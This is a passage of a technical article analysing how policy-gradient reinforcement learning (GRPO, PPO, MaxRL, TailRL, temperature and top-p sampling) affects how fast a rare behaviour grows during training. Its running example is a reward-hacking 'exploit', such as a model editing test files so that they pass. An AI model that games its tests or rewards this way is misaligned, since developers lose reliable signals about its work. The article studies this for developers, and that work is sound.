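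Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.4. One can think of the actions as an exploit that always works, an ordinary method that succeeds nine times in ten and a poor method that succeeds one time in ten. They compare two starting points, both of which put 94 percent on the poor method:

- With 5 percent on the best action and 1 percent on the mediocre one, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations.
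- With 1 percent on the best action and 5 percent on the mediocre one, it takes more than 7,000 iterations to escape from the mediocre action.

At the slower starting point, the mean reward is 0.149, so the best and mediocre actions both have large advantages, 0.851 and 0.751. But the mediocre action is five times as common, so its logit rises 4.4 times as fast, and it soon has most of the probability. If the probabilities reach, for example, 5 percent for the best action, 60 percent for the mediocre one and 35 percent for the poor one, the next update makes the best action less likely, even though it has the highest reward.

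The poor method is what keeps the trap closed. As long as the model still uses it sometimes, the mean reward stays below 0.9, the mediocre action has a positive advantage, and training reinforces it at almost full strength because it is so common. Near the point where the mediocre action has nearly all the probability, the best action's logit grows faster only if

$$\frac{\pi(\text{best})}{\pi(\text{poor})} \ge \frac{r_{\text{mediocre}}-r_{\text{poor}}}{2\,(r_{\text{best}}-r_{\text{mediocre}})}$$

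which here means that the best action must be at least four times as common as the poor one. Training eventually brings this about, since it lowers the poor action's logit and raises the best one's, but both changes are slow when both actions are rare. Without the poor action, the two-action law gives about 1,350 updates from a 1 percent start, so the trap makes the wait at least five times longer. A smaller reward difference between the best and mediocre actions makes the condition harder to meet.

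Mei and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients always converges to the maximum mean reward. After $t$ updates at their learning rate, the mean reward is within $1/(c^2t)$ of that maximum, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has during training. The guarantee is weak if $c$ is tiny. If $c$ is 1 in 10,000, it ensures a mean reward within 0.01 of the maximum only after 10 billion updates.

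Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* that any method that optimizes expected reward through a softmax depends on where it starts. They call the pull of poor starting points a "softmax gravity well".

### An exponential lower bound

How bad can the wait get? Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem in which the best action is not rare at the start. The model makes a long series of decisions, each in one of many situations, or states, with at most three actions per state and equal starting probabilities. They proved that ordinary softmax policy gradient needs at least

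$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average reward shortfall down to 0.07, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Individual rewards lie between −1 and 1.

In a chain of states, each state takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the number of updates taken by the state two places before it. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the state two places after that takes more than 5 million. The model can't learn the right action in a later state until it has learned the earlier ones, and until then training reinforces the wrong action there.

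The theorem assumes exact gradients, a discount factor above 0.96, a small learning rate and a number of states that grows at least as fast as the sixth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. It shows that some problems take exponentially long to solve, using a chain designed to be one of them. A language model also makes a long series of decisions when it chooses tokens, but the proof doesn't imply that coding tasks have the chain's structure. Li and colleagues note that the natural gradient, which underlies PPO, avoids the exponential wait. PPO only approximates the natural gradient, so the better guarantee doesn't automatically carry over.

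### Changing the update to help rare actions

An entropy bonus, a common way to keep rare actions from disappearing, rewards the model for spreading its probability over many actions. With a bonus of weight $\lambda$, the effective gap in the two-action law becomes $\Delta+\lambda\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. For an exploit with probability 1 in 10,000 and a true gap of 0.05, a weight of 0.01 raises the effective gap to 0.14 and makes early growth almost three times as fast. The bonus gives the same boost to every other equally rare output, including useless ones.

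A strong bonus also changes which policy is best. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) studied a simulated car that has to cross a hill to reach a deeper valley. A bonus of weight 0.5 removed the inferior local optimum, but the remaining optimum returned 64.1, compared with 71.8 for the best policy without a bonus.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, keep the reward the same and change how much each action counts. They multiply each action's term in the gradient by

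$$w(a) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{U(a)\,\ell(a)}{T}\right), \qquad U(a)=r(a)-V, \quad \ell(a) = -\ln\pi(a)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, $U$ is the advantage, $\ell$ is the surprisal (large for rare actions) and $T$ is a temperature. A rare action that does well gets a weight near 1, a rare action that does badly gets a weight near 0, and a very common action gets about 0.5. As $T$ approaches zero, the method drops every action with a negative advantage.

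Suppose the best, mediocre and poor actions in the earlier example have probabilities of 1, 94 and 5 percent. Under the ordinary gradient, the mediocre action's logit rises about 26 times as fast as the best one's. The zero-temperature version removes the poor action's term, and the best action's logit then rises slightly faster than the mediocre one's (0.00101 against 0.00089 per unit of learning rate).

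Mei and Osband prove that, with exact gradients and separate logits, the method converges to the best policy at any temperature. For the zero-temperature version, they also bound the time needed to escape from near a mediocre action $j$:

$$\text{time} \le \frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(\text{best})}$$

Here $K$ is the number of actions, $\Delta$ is the gap between the best action and action $j$, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the total starting probability of all actions other than $j$. The bound covers the time until the best action catches up with $j$ or the policy leaves the neighborhood of $j$, whichever comes first. It requires the best action to have at least $1/K$ of the probability not on $j$.

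The escape-time bound is logarithmic in the starting probability ratio, but it also contains a factor of $1/\varepsilon_0$, so it doesn't give the constant-rate law. Because of the $1/K$ requirement, $\varepsilon_0$ can't be more than $K$ times the best action's starting probability $p$, so the bound is always at least $4/(\Delta p)$ times the logarithm. With two actions, dropping the negative-advantage action changes the growth of the log-odds from $2\eta\Delta p(1-p)$ to $2\eta\Delta p(1-p)^2$, which is slightly slower. An exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 would still take about $5{,}000/(\eta\Delta)$ updates to become common. The method removes the trap that poor actions create, but rare actions still grow slowly at first.

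Their experiments fit this reading. In a three-action bandit, they started the policy with nearly all its probability on the mediocre action and shrank the reward gap from 0.5 to 0.01. Escape time grew almost in proportion to one over the gap under the new method, and faster than that under the ordinary gradient. They also trained a small network to give the same wrong answer to every image of a handwritten digit, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then retrained it to identify the digits, with a reward of 1 for the right answer. After 10,000 steps of retraining, the ordinary method's error was higher the longer the wrong training had lasted, while the new method's error was about the same throughout. The network used Adam and shared its parameters across images, so the trap can persist despite both, at least in a small network with ten possible answers.

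The proofs do not extend to shared parameters, and Mei and Osband give a counterexample. One parameter sets the probability of an action in two equally common situations. The action's reward is 10 in one and −100 in the other. The ordinary gradient correctly drives the probability to zero, but the zero-temperature version settles at 1 in 11 because it discards the large negative signal. A developer who penalized an exploit heavily on a few prompts could likewise fail to eliminate it.

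### Sampling noise and early luck

A real run estimates its gradients from samples, so the constant-rate law describes only the average update. Suppose the exploit earns 1, everything else earns 0, the model samples one rollout per update, and the baseline is the mean reward. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the sampled natural gradient divides the advantage by the probability of the sampled action. At an exploit rate of 1 in 10,000, nearly every update raises the exploit's log-odds by only about $0.0001\eta$, and roughly one in 10,000 raises them by about $10{,}000\eta$. The average is $\eta$, but almost all of it comes from the rare updates that sample the exploit. Sampling also limits how fast the exploit can grow under the ordinary law. With $\eta\Delta=1$, that law gives 5,000 updates, but it takes 10,000 rollouts on average to see one exploit.

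Larger steps also make the outcome depend more on which actions happen to be sampled early. Chung and colleagues used two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, so even the worse action had a positive advantage. Whichever action the model sampled became more likely, and the model then sampled it more often. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs settled on the worse action, in order of increasing step size.

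They also derived a lower bound on the chance that the model never samples the better action. For a starting rate of 1 in 10,000 and a step size of 0.1, the bound is 99.9 percent. With a baseline between 0 and 1, both possible updates favor the better action, which removes the problem.

In a three-action problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimizes gradient noise could leave the policy stuck on the 0.7 action, while a higher, noisier baseline led to the best action every time. The cause is similar to that of the trap above. When the baseline is below 0.7, every sample of the 0.7 action reinforces it.

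*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) explains these failures with a "committal rate", which measures how fast the total probability of all other actions would shrink if the model kept sampling the same action. If that probability shrinks faster than $1/t$, the chances of sampling another action add up to a finite number, so there is a positive probability that the model never samples another action again. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that using the mean reward as the baseline makes the natural gradient less committal and can ensure that it converges to the best policy.

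Ordinary policy gradient settles on one action more slowly, because its updates shrink as the policy becomes certain. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in bandits, policy gradient with sampled actions converges to the best action at any learning rate, even without a baseline. Earlier proofs needed a small rate chosen for each problem. But the guarantee applies only to unlimited training, so a run of a few hundred steps can end with the policy still favoring the mediocre action, or with the exploit never sampled.

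## The weight one rare success gets in an update

The growth laws average over everything the model might write, but in an actual run the first exploit appears in a single rollout. Its effect depends on how the training code turns that rollout's reward into an advantage and how the optimizer turns the advantage into a parameter update.

Take a group of $N$ rollouts with rewards of 0 or 1 and exactly one success. The mean reward is $1/N$, so the success has an advantage of $1-1/N$ and each failure has an advantage of $-1/N$. In its original form, GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which for $k$ successes is

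$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(N-k)}}{N}$$

With $k=1$, the lone success's advantage becomes

$$\frac{1-1/N}{\sqrt{N-1}/N} = \sqrt{N-1}$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation raises a lone success's advantage from 0.94 to 3.9 in a group of 16, and from 0.98 to 7.9 in a group of 64. Each failure's advantage grows in magnitude by the same factor. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how dropping the division shrinks a lone success's advantage nearly threefold in groups of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

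### One success in sixteen against eight

A group's effect on the model also depends on how many of its rollouts share the credit. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with 0/1 rewards and the division, a group's update is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the successful rollouts and $\bar s_-$ is the same average over the failures. Without the division, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, the factor in front is $\sigma^2$. That factor is the group's total push. The table gives it for groups of 16.

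| Successes in the group | Advantage of each success, no division | Advantage of each success, with division | Group's push, no division | Group's push, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.87 | 0.059 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.059 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In groups of 16, dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation about doubles the weight of a lone success relative to the evenly split groups that prompts of middling difficulty produce. It raises the contribution of a group with one success from 0.23 to 0.48 times that of a group with eight. In groups of 64, the ratio between a lone success and an even split rises from 0.06 to 0.25. The benefit is largest when the rest of the group fails. An exploit that shares its group with 14 intended solutions gets an advantage of only 0.26, even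 after the division.

The two-action growth law converts these figures into waiting times. On a prompt where everything but the exploit fails, an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 reaches one half after about $5{,}300/\eta$ updates with groups of 16 and no division, and after about $1{,}300/\eta$ with the division. Infinitely large groups would have a push of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and a wait of about $100/\eta$, but only groups of well over 10,000 rollouts come close to that limit. At ordinary group sizes, the division makes early growth several times faster, but the wait still scales with $1/p$. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) similarly prove in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* that, in a simplified model with two possible responses, the expected time GRPO needs grows at least in proportion to $1/p$.

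A success's advantage falls short of its large-group limit because the success rate can't be measured from a small group. If the true success rate $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the correct standardized advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, or about 100, but a group of 16 with one success gives 3.9. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the success rate is below $1/N$, a group containing both successes and failures always underestimates a success's advantage before dividing by the standard deviation, and underestimates it on average afterward. Without the division, the error is tiny (0.94 against 0.9999), so the bias matters mainly for standardized advantages.

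Bay and Yearick tested the arithmetic in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each with one adjustable success probability. GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled. The test was favorable because the simulated prompts shared no parameters and had no competing behaviors. An experiment with a language model, covered later, suggests the opposite, since dividing the advantages raised the number of successes needed by about half.

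### When every rollout fails

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero before the division, and the group has no effect through the reward. At a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, on prompts that the model can't otherwise solve, this happens in 99.8 percent of groups of 16. Bay and Yearick estimate that it would happen in 44 percent of groups of 8 on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. That figure includes groups in which every rollout succeeds.

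DAPO, another GRPO variant, discards silent groups and samples replacements. This can change how much a rare success counts, though it doesn't make one more likely in a given rollout. If only one of the 16 groups in a batch is mixed, averaging over all 16 gives that group a sixteenth of the weight it would get from averaging over mixed groups alone.

PPO handles failures differently because it compares each rollout with a value function's prediction. If the value function predicts a reward of 0.3 on a hard prompt and all 16 rollouts fail, each has an advantage of about −0.3, and the update makes all of them less likely. The probability they lose is spread over the outputs the model did not sample, in proportion to how likely each already was, so the exploit becomes no more likely relative to other unsampled outputs. As the value function trains on more failures, its prediction for the prompt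 falls toward zero, and further failures change the policy less. A rare success would then have an advantage close to 1.

Unlike a group mean, a value function can also help credit individual steps within a rollout. If it has learned from exploits on other prompts that opening the test file tends to precede a reward, its prediction rises when the model opens the file. PPO can then reinforce that step even if the later edit fails. But the value function has to learn this from the same rare successes, so it is unlikely to help with the first few.

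### How much the size of the reward matters

A larger reward does not make up for a low starting rate when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying every reward by ten, or adding a constant to all of them, then leaves every advantage unchanged. The size of a lone exploit's reward also cancels out, so an exploit that earns 1.05 in a group where the other 15 rollouts earn 1 gets the same advantage, 3.9, as one that earns 100. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, only the sign of the difference between the two rewards affects the advantages.

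Without the division, the size of the reward affects the update. An output's average push on its own logit is its probability times its advantage, so an exploit with probability 1 in 10,000 and an advantage of 100 gets the same average push as one with probability 1 in 100 and an advantage of 1. But the larger reward does not make the exploit appear sooner.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, under exact gradients, a mistaken reward on an improbable output has a negligible effect for a limited time. With a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, a reward error of 1 and a separate logit for each output, the guarantee keeps the policy within 1 percent of the policy trained on correct rewards for only about $0.5/\eta$ updates. In the two-action law, the exploit needs about $5{,}000/\eta$ updates to take over.

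The size of a success's reward also matters under group division when the reward is a sum of several terms, because the terms share one standard deviation. Suppose a group of 16 has one success worth 1 point, and an unrelated style score varies across the group with a standard deviation of 2. The success then has an expected advantage of about 0.47, compared with 3.9 without the style score. If the success is worth 10 points, its advantage is 3.0. *Two is better than one* (2026) gives the general rule that the term with the higher variance dominates, by the ratio of the standard deviations. Terms can also offset each other, as when successes earn a point for correctness and lose most of it to a length penalty. The total then barely varies, and dividing by a standard deviation near zero amplifies the remaining noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026)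 lists this among the causes of unstable training with several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each term separately before adding them, which would restore the lone success's advantage for its own term to 3.9 regardless of the style score.

Some methods normalize over the whole batch instead of each group. REINFORCE++, which Phan and colleagues describe, subtracts the batch's mean reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so one very large reward changes the advantage of every other rollout. In a batch of 256 where half the rollouts earn 1 and half earn 0, a success has an advantage of +1 and a failure −1. If one failure is replaced by a rollout that earns 100, that rollout's advantage is about +15.9, and the other advantages shrink to about +0.02 for a success and −0.14 for a failure.

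| Rollout | Advantage before | Advantage with one reward of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | +1 | +0.02 |
| Ordinary failure | −1 | −0.14 |
| The rollout that earns 100 | – | +15.9 |

The gap between success and failure shrinks from 2 to 0.16, so the model learns very little from ordinary solutions in that step. If the large reward exceeds 128, the batch mean rises above 1 and every correct solution gets a negative advantage. An exploit that inflates an unbounded score, such as a speed measurement, would gain a large weight and weaken the reinforcement of competing solutions. Normalizing each group separately limits the damage to one group.

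### Clipping the probability ratio

The clipping in PPO and GRPO also affects how much one batch can reinforce a token. For a token with advantage $A$, Phan and colleagues give the clipped objective as

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. The 20 percent limit mentioned earlier corresponds to $\epsilon=0.2$, or a ratio of 1.2.

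Suppose the exploit depends on one decisive token with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If no batch could raise that probability by more than 20 percent, reaching one half would take at least 47 updates ($\ln 5{,}000/\ln 1.2 \approx 46.7$), each from a batch that contains the token. With 256 rollouts per step and a rise of exactly 20 percent each time a batch contains the token, the climb would take about 270 steps on average, because the first few appearances would be far apart.

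The ratio can still exceed the limit of 1.2. Clipping removes the token's gradient only after the ratio has passed the limit, and it does not bring the ratio back down. A single large step can move it from 1 to 3. Updates that reinforce other tokens can also raise it, since all tokens share the model's parameters. The limit also applies to each token separately. If an exploit consists of ten unlikely tokens and each becomes 20 percent more probable, the whole sequence becomes 6.2 times as probable.

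If each batch gets only one gradient step, clipping has no effect. The model being updated is still the one that generated the rollouts, so every ratio is 1 and the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one. The next batch comes from the updated model, so its ratios also start at 1.

### Gradient clipping, the optimizer and the KL penalty

Gradient clipping shrinks a batch's whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, often 1, so that its length equals the limit. If a rare success makes the gradient four times as long as the limit, the success and everything else in the batch lose three quarters of their effect. Clipping doesn't change the balance between the exploit and competing behaviors within that batch, but it reduces the batch's weight relative to other batches. If the gradient exceeds the limit at every step, multiplying all the rewards by a constant changes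 nothing.

Adam has a similar effect on each parameter because it divides by the typical gradient size. If a parameter receives no gradient until the first exploit, at step 40, then with Adam's usual settings that one success eventually moves it by about seven times the learning rate, mostly over the next 20 steps, whether the exploit's advantage was 0.94 or 3.9. Parameters that other rollouts also use already have a large typical gradient size, so a success with four times the advantage moves them almost four times as far. How much advantage normalization helps a rare exploit therefore depends on how many parameters the exploit shares with ordinary solutions.

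A higher learning rate speeds up the growth of the exploit and of more common behaviors equally. Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, trained a simulated agent in a small two-dimensional world with a nearby goal worth 1 and a distant goal worth 10. They tried 800 randomly chosen learning rates for up to 2,000 updates each. Rates below the best one usually led to a good policy, but slowly. Just above the best rate, runs took longer and failed more often, because the policy became nearly deterministic before it had learned to reach the distant goal. The problem persisted when they rescaled the gradient with RMSprop, a relative of Adam, and also appeared with PPO. The agent and its world were tiny, but the failure is the same kind as in the bandit problems where a common, mediocre action grows first.

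GRPO's KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes drift from the reference model, so it has no effect on an exploit that is still at its starting rate and barely slows the first few doublings. It slows growth more as the log-odds approach a ceiling $\Delta/\beta$ above their starting value, where $\Delta$ is the gap in reward. With a gap of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.2, an exploit that started at 1 in 10,000 stops growing at 1.5 percent. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation makes the reward term about four times as large in groups of 16 while the exploit is rare, so the same $\beta$ restrains the exploit less. The penalty also acts in groups where every rollout fails, pulling the model back toward the reference, which can restore an exploit that earlier updates had made rarer.

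### Objectives that favor rare high rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it can't change the balance between an exploit and a more common method in that group. Ramasubramanian and colleagues change the objective instead. For 0/1 rewards, their method reduces to an earlier one called MaxRL, which maximizes the logarithm of the success probability $q$. The gradient of $\log q$ is the gradient of $q$ divided by $q$, so prompts with rare successes count for more. In a group with $M$ successes, each success gets a weight of $1/M$, minus the group's average weight of $1/N$. To compare these weights with GRPO's advantages, multiply them by $N$:

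| Method, groups of 16 | Advantage of a lone success | Advantage of each of 8 successes | Push of a one-success group relative to an eight-success group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Division by standard deviation | 3.9 | 1 | 0.48 |
| MaxRL | 15 | 1 | 1.9 |

Under MaxRL, a group with one success pushes almost twice as hard as a group with eight. The growth law then gives a wait of about $330/\eta$ for a behavior that starts at 1 in 10,000, which is shorter than before. A group can't give a lone success more than $N-1$ times the usual weight, so the wait stays proportional to $1/p$ until the group size approaches $1/p$. With groups that large, growth would follow the constant-rate law of the natural gradient.

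Tail-likelihood training (TailRL) extends this to rewards that vary continuously. It treats every reward level as a separate pass mark and maximizes the average, over all pass marks, of the log-probability of exceeding it. In practice, each level has a fixed amount of credit, which the rollouts above it share equally. Suppose a task rewards a program by how many times faster it runs than the original, with 0 for an incorrect program. A group of 16 rollouts has 12 incorrect programs, three copies of the original that earn 1, and one rewrite that earns 3. The copies and the rewrite share the credit between 0 and 1 equally, and the rewrite gets all the credit between 1 and 3. After subtracting the group average, the rewrite's weight is 2.06 and each copy's is 0.06. With ordinary mean-centered advantages, the rewrite's weight would be 2.63 and each copy's 0.63, so the three copies together would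 get about 70 percent as much reinforcement as the rewrite.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues ran this task with Qwen3-1.7B and 16 rollouts per program. Before training, 74.4 percent of rollouts were incorrect, 23.5 percent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 percent were correct and faster. They compared TailRL with GRPO and RLOO, which uses the mean of the other rollouts as its baseline and amounts to GRPO without the division. GRPO and RLOO both converged on copying the input. More than 98 percent of their programs were correct, and their mean reward settled just below 1. TailRL's programs failed more often, but its mean reward reached 2.92. When each trained model got 1,024 attempts at each program, the best attempt averaged a 7.7-fold speedup under TailRL, 0.98 under GRPO and 0.96 under RLOO. Each method trained for one pass over the data, and TailRL was still improving at the end.

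Their maze experiment started from much lower rates. They pretrained a transformer with 3 million parameters and kept seven checkpoints, which found a shortest path in 0.012 to 0.83 percent of attempts. They then ran reinforcement learning for 5,000 steps of 4,096 rollouts each. TailRL learned reliably from the lowest starting rates, but GRPO and RLOO did not. At higher rates, the three methods performed about equally well. GRPO began to improve at a lower starting rate than RLOO, which is some evidence that the division helps, although GRPO's results varied from seed to seed.

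The failures occurred even though, at a constant rate of 0.012 percent, the run would have contained about 2,500 shortest paths. The likely obstacle was that the reward gave partial credit for ending closer to the goal or reaching it by a longer route. Shang and colleagues find that rewarding partly correct outputs can hurt when the starting model produces them noticeably more often than fully correct ones.

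Ramasubramanian and colleagues did not test reward hacks, but the weights depend only on the reward, so a rare exploit with the highest score in its group would get the same boost as a rare good solution. A wrong answer that the grader passes by mistake would also get this boost, with an advantage of 15 in a group with 15 failures.

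## Temperature and top-p limits on what can be sampled

How often a behavior appears in training depends on both the model's probabilities and the sampler, the code that picks each token. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. A plain sampler draws directly from those probabilities, so every token has some chance of being picked. Most samplers have settings that change the probabilities before the draw.

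Temperature, written $T$, raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi_T(v) = \frac{\pi(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_w \pi(w)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as "nucleus sampling", keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$. Both methods rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep and set all others to exactly zero.

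Suppose a model working on a programming problem has written "First, I'll" and has five possible next words.

| Next word | Model's probability | Temperature 0.6 | Top-k of 2 | Top-p of 0.95 | Temperature 0.6, then top-p of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| solve | 60% | 77.4% | 70.6% | 60.6% | 81.1% |
| check | 25% | 18.0% | 29.4% | 25.3% | 18.9% |
| read | 9% | 3.3% | 0 | 9.1% | 0 |
| test | 5% | 1.2% | 0 | 5.1% | 0 |
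| edit | 1% | 0.08% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an exploit has to begin with "edit" here, temperature 0.6 makes it about 12 times rarer, which a larger run could make up for, but top-p truncation prevents it from being sampled at all. Samplers usually apply the temperature before the top-p cut, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so a low temperature removes "read" and "test" from the nucleus, though top-p alone would keep them.

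In many contexts, truncation leaves only one token to sample. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) found that top-p allowed only "is" after "My name" and only "Trump" after "Donald". *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) found that the most probable token alone exceeded the top-p threshold at 60 percent of positions in training rollouts from a model with 9 billion parameters.

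### Two exploits that start at 1 in 10,000

The table compares two exploits that a plain sampler produces about equally often, giving their rates and the number expected in the example run of 51,200 rollouts. One requires a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, in a context where another token has nearly all the rest. The other requires taking a 40 percent option over a 60 percent option at each of ten choices, which has a probability of $0.4^{10}$, also about 1 in 10,000.

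| Sampler | Single-token exploit | Expected in the run | Ten-choice exploit | Expected in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 1 in 10,000 | 5.1 | 1 in 9,500 | 5.4 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 9,500 | 5.4 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 1 in 4.6 million | 0.01 | 1 in 53,000 | 0.97 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 1 in 2,200 | 24 | 1 in 6,400 | 8.0 |

Sampling at temperature 0.6 makes the single-token exploit 464 times rarer, reducing its probability from about 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10 million. The ten-choice exploit becomes only 5.5 times rarer, because each 40 percent choice falls to 34 percent. Low temperature can also make an exploit more common. If the 40 percent option were the most likely at every choice, with three alternatives at 20 percent each, temperature 0.6 would raise it to 51 percent and make the exploit about 12 times as common.

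Top-p sampling at 0.95 never removes a token with a probability above 5 percent, because the tokens ranked above it add up to less than 95 percent. An exploit with a starting rate of 1 in 10,000 can therefore still be sampled if its rarity is spread evenly over four or more choices, since each then has a probability of at least 10 percent. Truncation blocks a behavior only if it needs at least one token the model finds very unlikely in its context, even if the rest of the rollout is ordinary. The early exploits that EleutherAI traced to innocent-looking reasoning may be harder to block for this reason, though their reasoning could still have ended in one improbable line of code.

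A developer can check whether the sampler could produce a particular exploit without drawing any rollouts. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines an exclusion rate for human text, based on how often the next word a person wrote falls outside the set the sampler would keep. Applying the same test to a written-out exploit shows whether the sampler would exclude any of its tokens. The result applies only to that wording of the exploit.

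Starting rates measured under one sampler don't carry over to a run that uses another. (Countdown-Code, a coding experiment covered later, measured hack rates at several test temperatures.)

The set of tokens that top-p removes also changes as the model trains. Suppose an intended token has a probability of 94 percent and an exploit token has 6 percent. Top-p of 0.95 keeps both. If training raises the intended token to 95 percent, top-p keeps only that token, and the exploit's rate drops from 6 percent to zero. Without truncation, the exploit would still appear in 5 percent of samples and could recover. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) cites a finding that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's responses so much that it loses correct answers it used to reach. Truncation would make such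 losses harder to reverse.

### How a blocked behavior can still appear

Truncation blocks a token only in particular contexts. The same parameters set the token's probability in every context, so rewarding "edit" on problems where the model already uses it 10 percent of the time can raise its probability on problems where it was below the cutoff. For the single-token exploit, this indirect effect would have to raise the token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to just over 5 percent, which takes about two thirds of the log-odds increase needed to reach one half. The observed exploit rate would then jump from zero to about 5 percent, or 13 exploits in a step of 256 rollouts.

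The model might also word the same behavior differently, writing "modify" or "change" instead of "edit", or it might first discuss the test file for a paragraph, after which "edit" is no longer unlikely. Truncation blocks an exploit completely only if it removes at least one token from every sequence that leads to it. Long reasoning makes this harder because it gives the model more ways to reach a context where the decisive token is likely.

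### When the sampler and the gradient use different distributions

To compute the gradient, the training code needs the probability of each token in a rollout. Some code computes it from the model's full distribution even when the rollouts came from a truncated one. But a constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged only if the rollouts come from the distribution that the gradient assumes. Otherwise, a constant $c$ added to every advantage changes the logits at a position by, on average,

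$$\eta\,c\,(\mu-\pi)$$

where $\mu$ is the sampler's distribution, $\pi$ is the model's and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For an excluded token, $\mu$ is zero, so its logit changes by $-\eta c\,\pi(v)$. If $c$ is negative, the token becomes more probable even though the run has never sampled it.

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, but $c$ can still be nonzero because the usual loss gives every token its rollout's advantage, and longer rollouts have more tokens. In a group of eight with four successes of 1,000 tokens and four failures of 2,000 tokens, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, but twice as many tokens have −0.5, so the average token has an advantage of −0.17. Wang and colleagues call this average the net advantage. The net advantage is usually negative because long rollouts fail more often, and a negative value pushes the model away from the sampler and toward the excluded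 tokens.

In one test of the effect, Qwen3.5-2B was trained on mathematics problems using responses sampled with top-k of 20 and then top-p of 0.95, while the gradient was computed over the full distribution. When over-length responses counted as failures, the net advantage was about −0.08, and the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, rose until its answers became incoherent. Accuracy on held-out problems dropped from 45.8 percent at step 0 to 28.1 percent at step 25 and zero at step 50. When over-length responses were left out of the update but still counted in the baseline, the net advantage was about +0.30 and entropy fell. Without truncation, the choice between these two rules for over-length responses made almost no difference over 15 steps. Sampling at temperature 0.7 with a gradient computed at temperature 1 shifted entropy in the same directions as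 truncation, and sampling at 1.2 reversed those directions.

This drift can also make a blocked exploit possible to sample, but it raises every excluded token's logit in proportion to the token's own probability, so it promotes nonsense as much as exploits. In a simplified model with only two levels of token probability, Wang and colleagues show that the excluded probability $x$ grows at a rate proportional to $x^2(1-x)$. As in the two-action growth law, $x$ rises slowly for a long time and then suddenly. The model may be close to useless by the time the drift makes an exploit possible to sample.

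A common correction for mismatched distributions weights each token by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the sampler. Under truncation, that ratio is the same for every kept token at a position. It averaged 0.99 in the runs, so the correction left 98 percent of the drift. Taking four clipped gradient steps per batch made the drift seven times as large.

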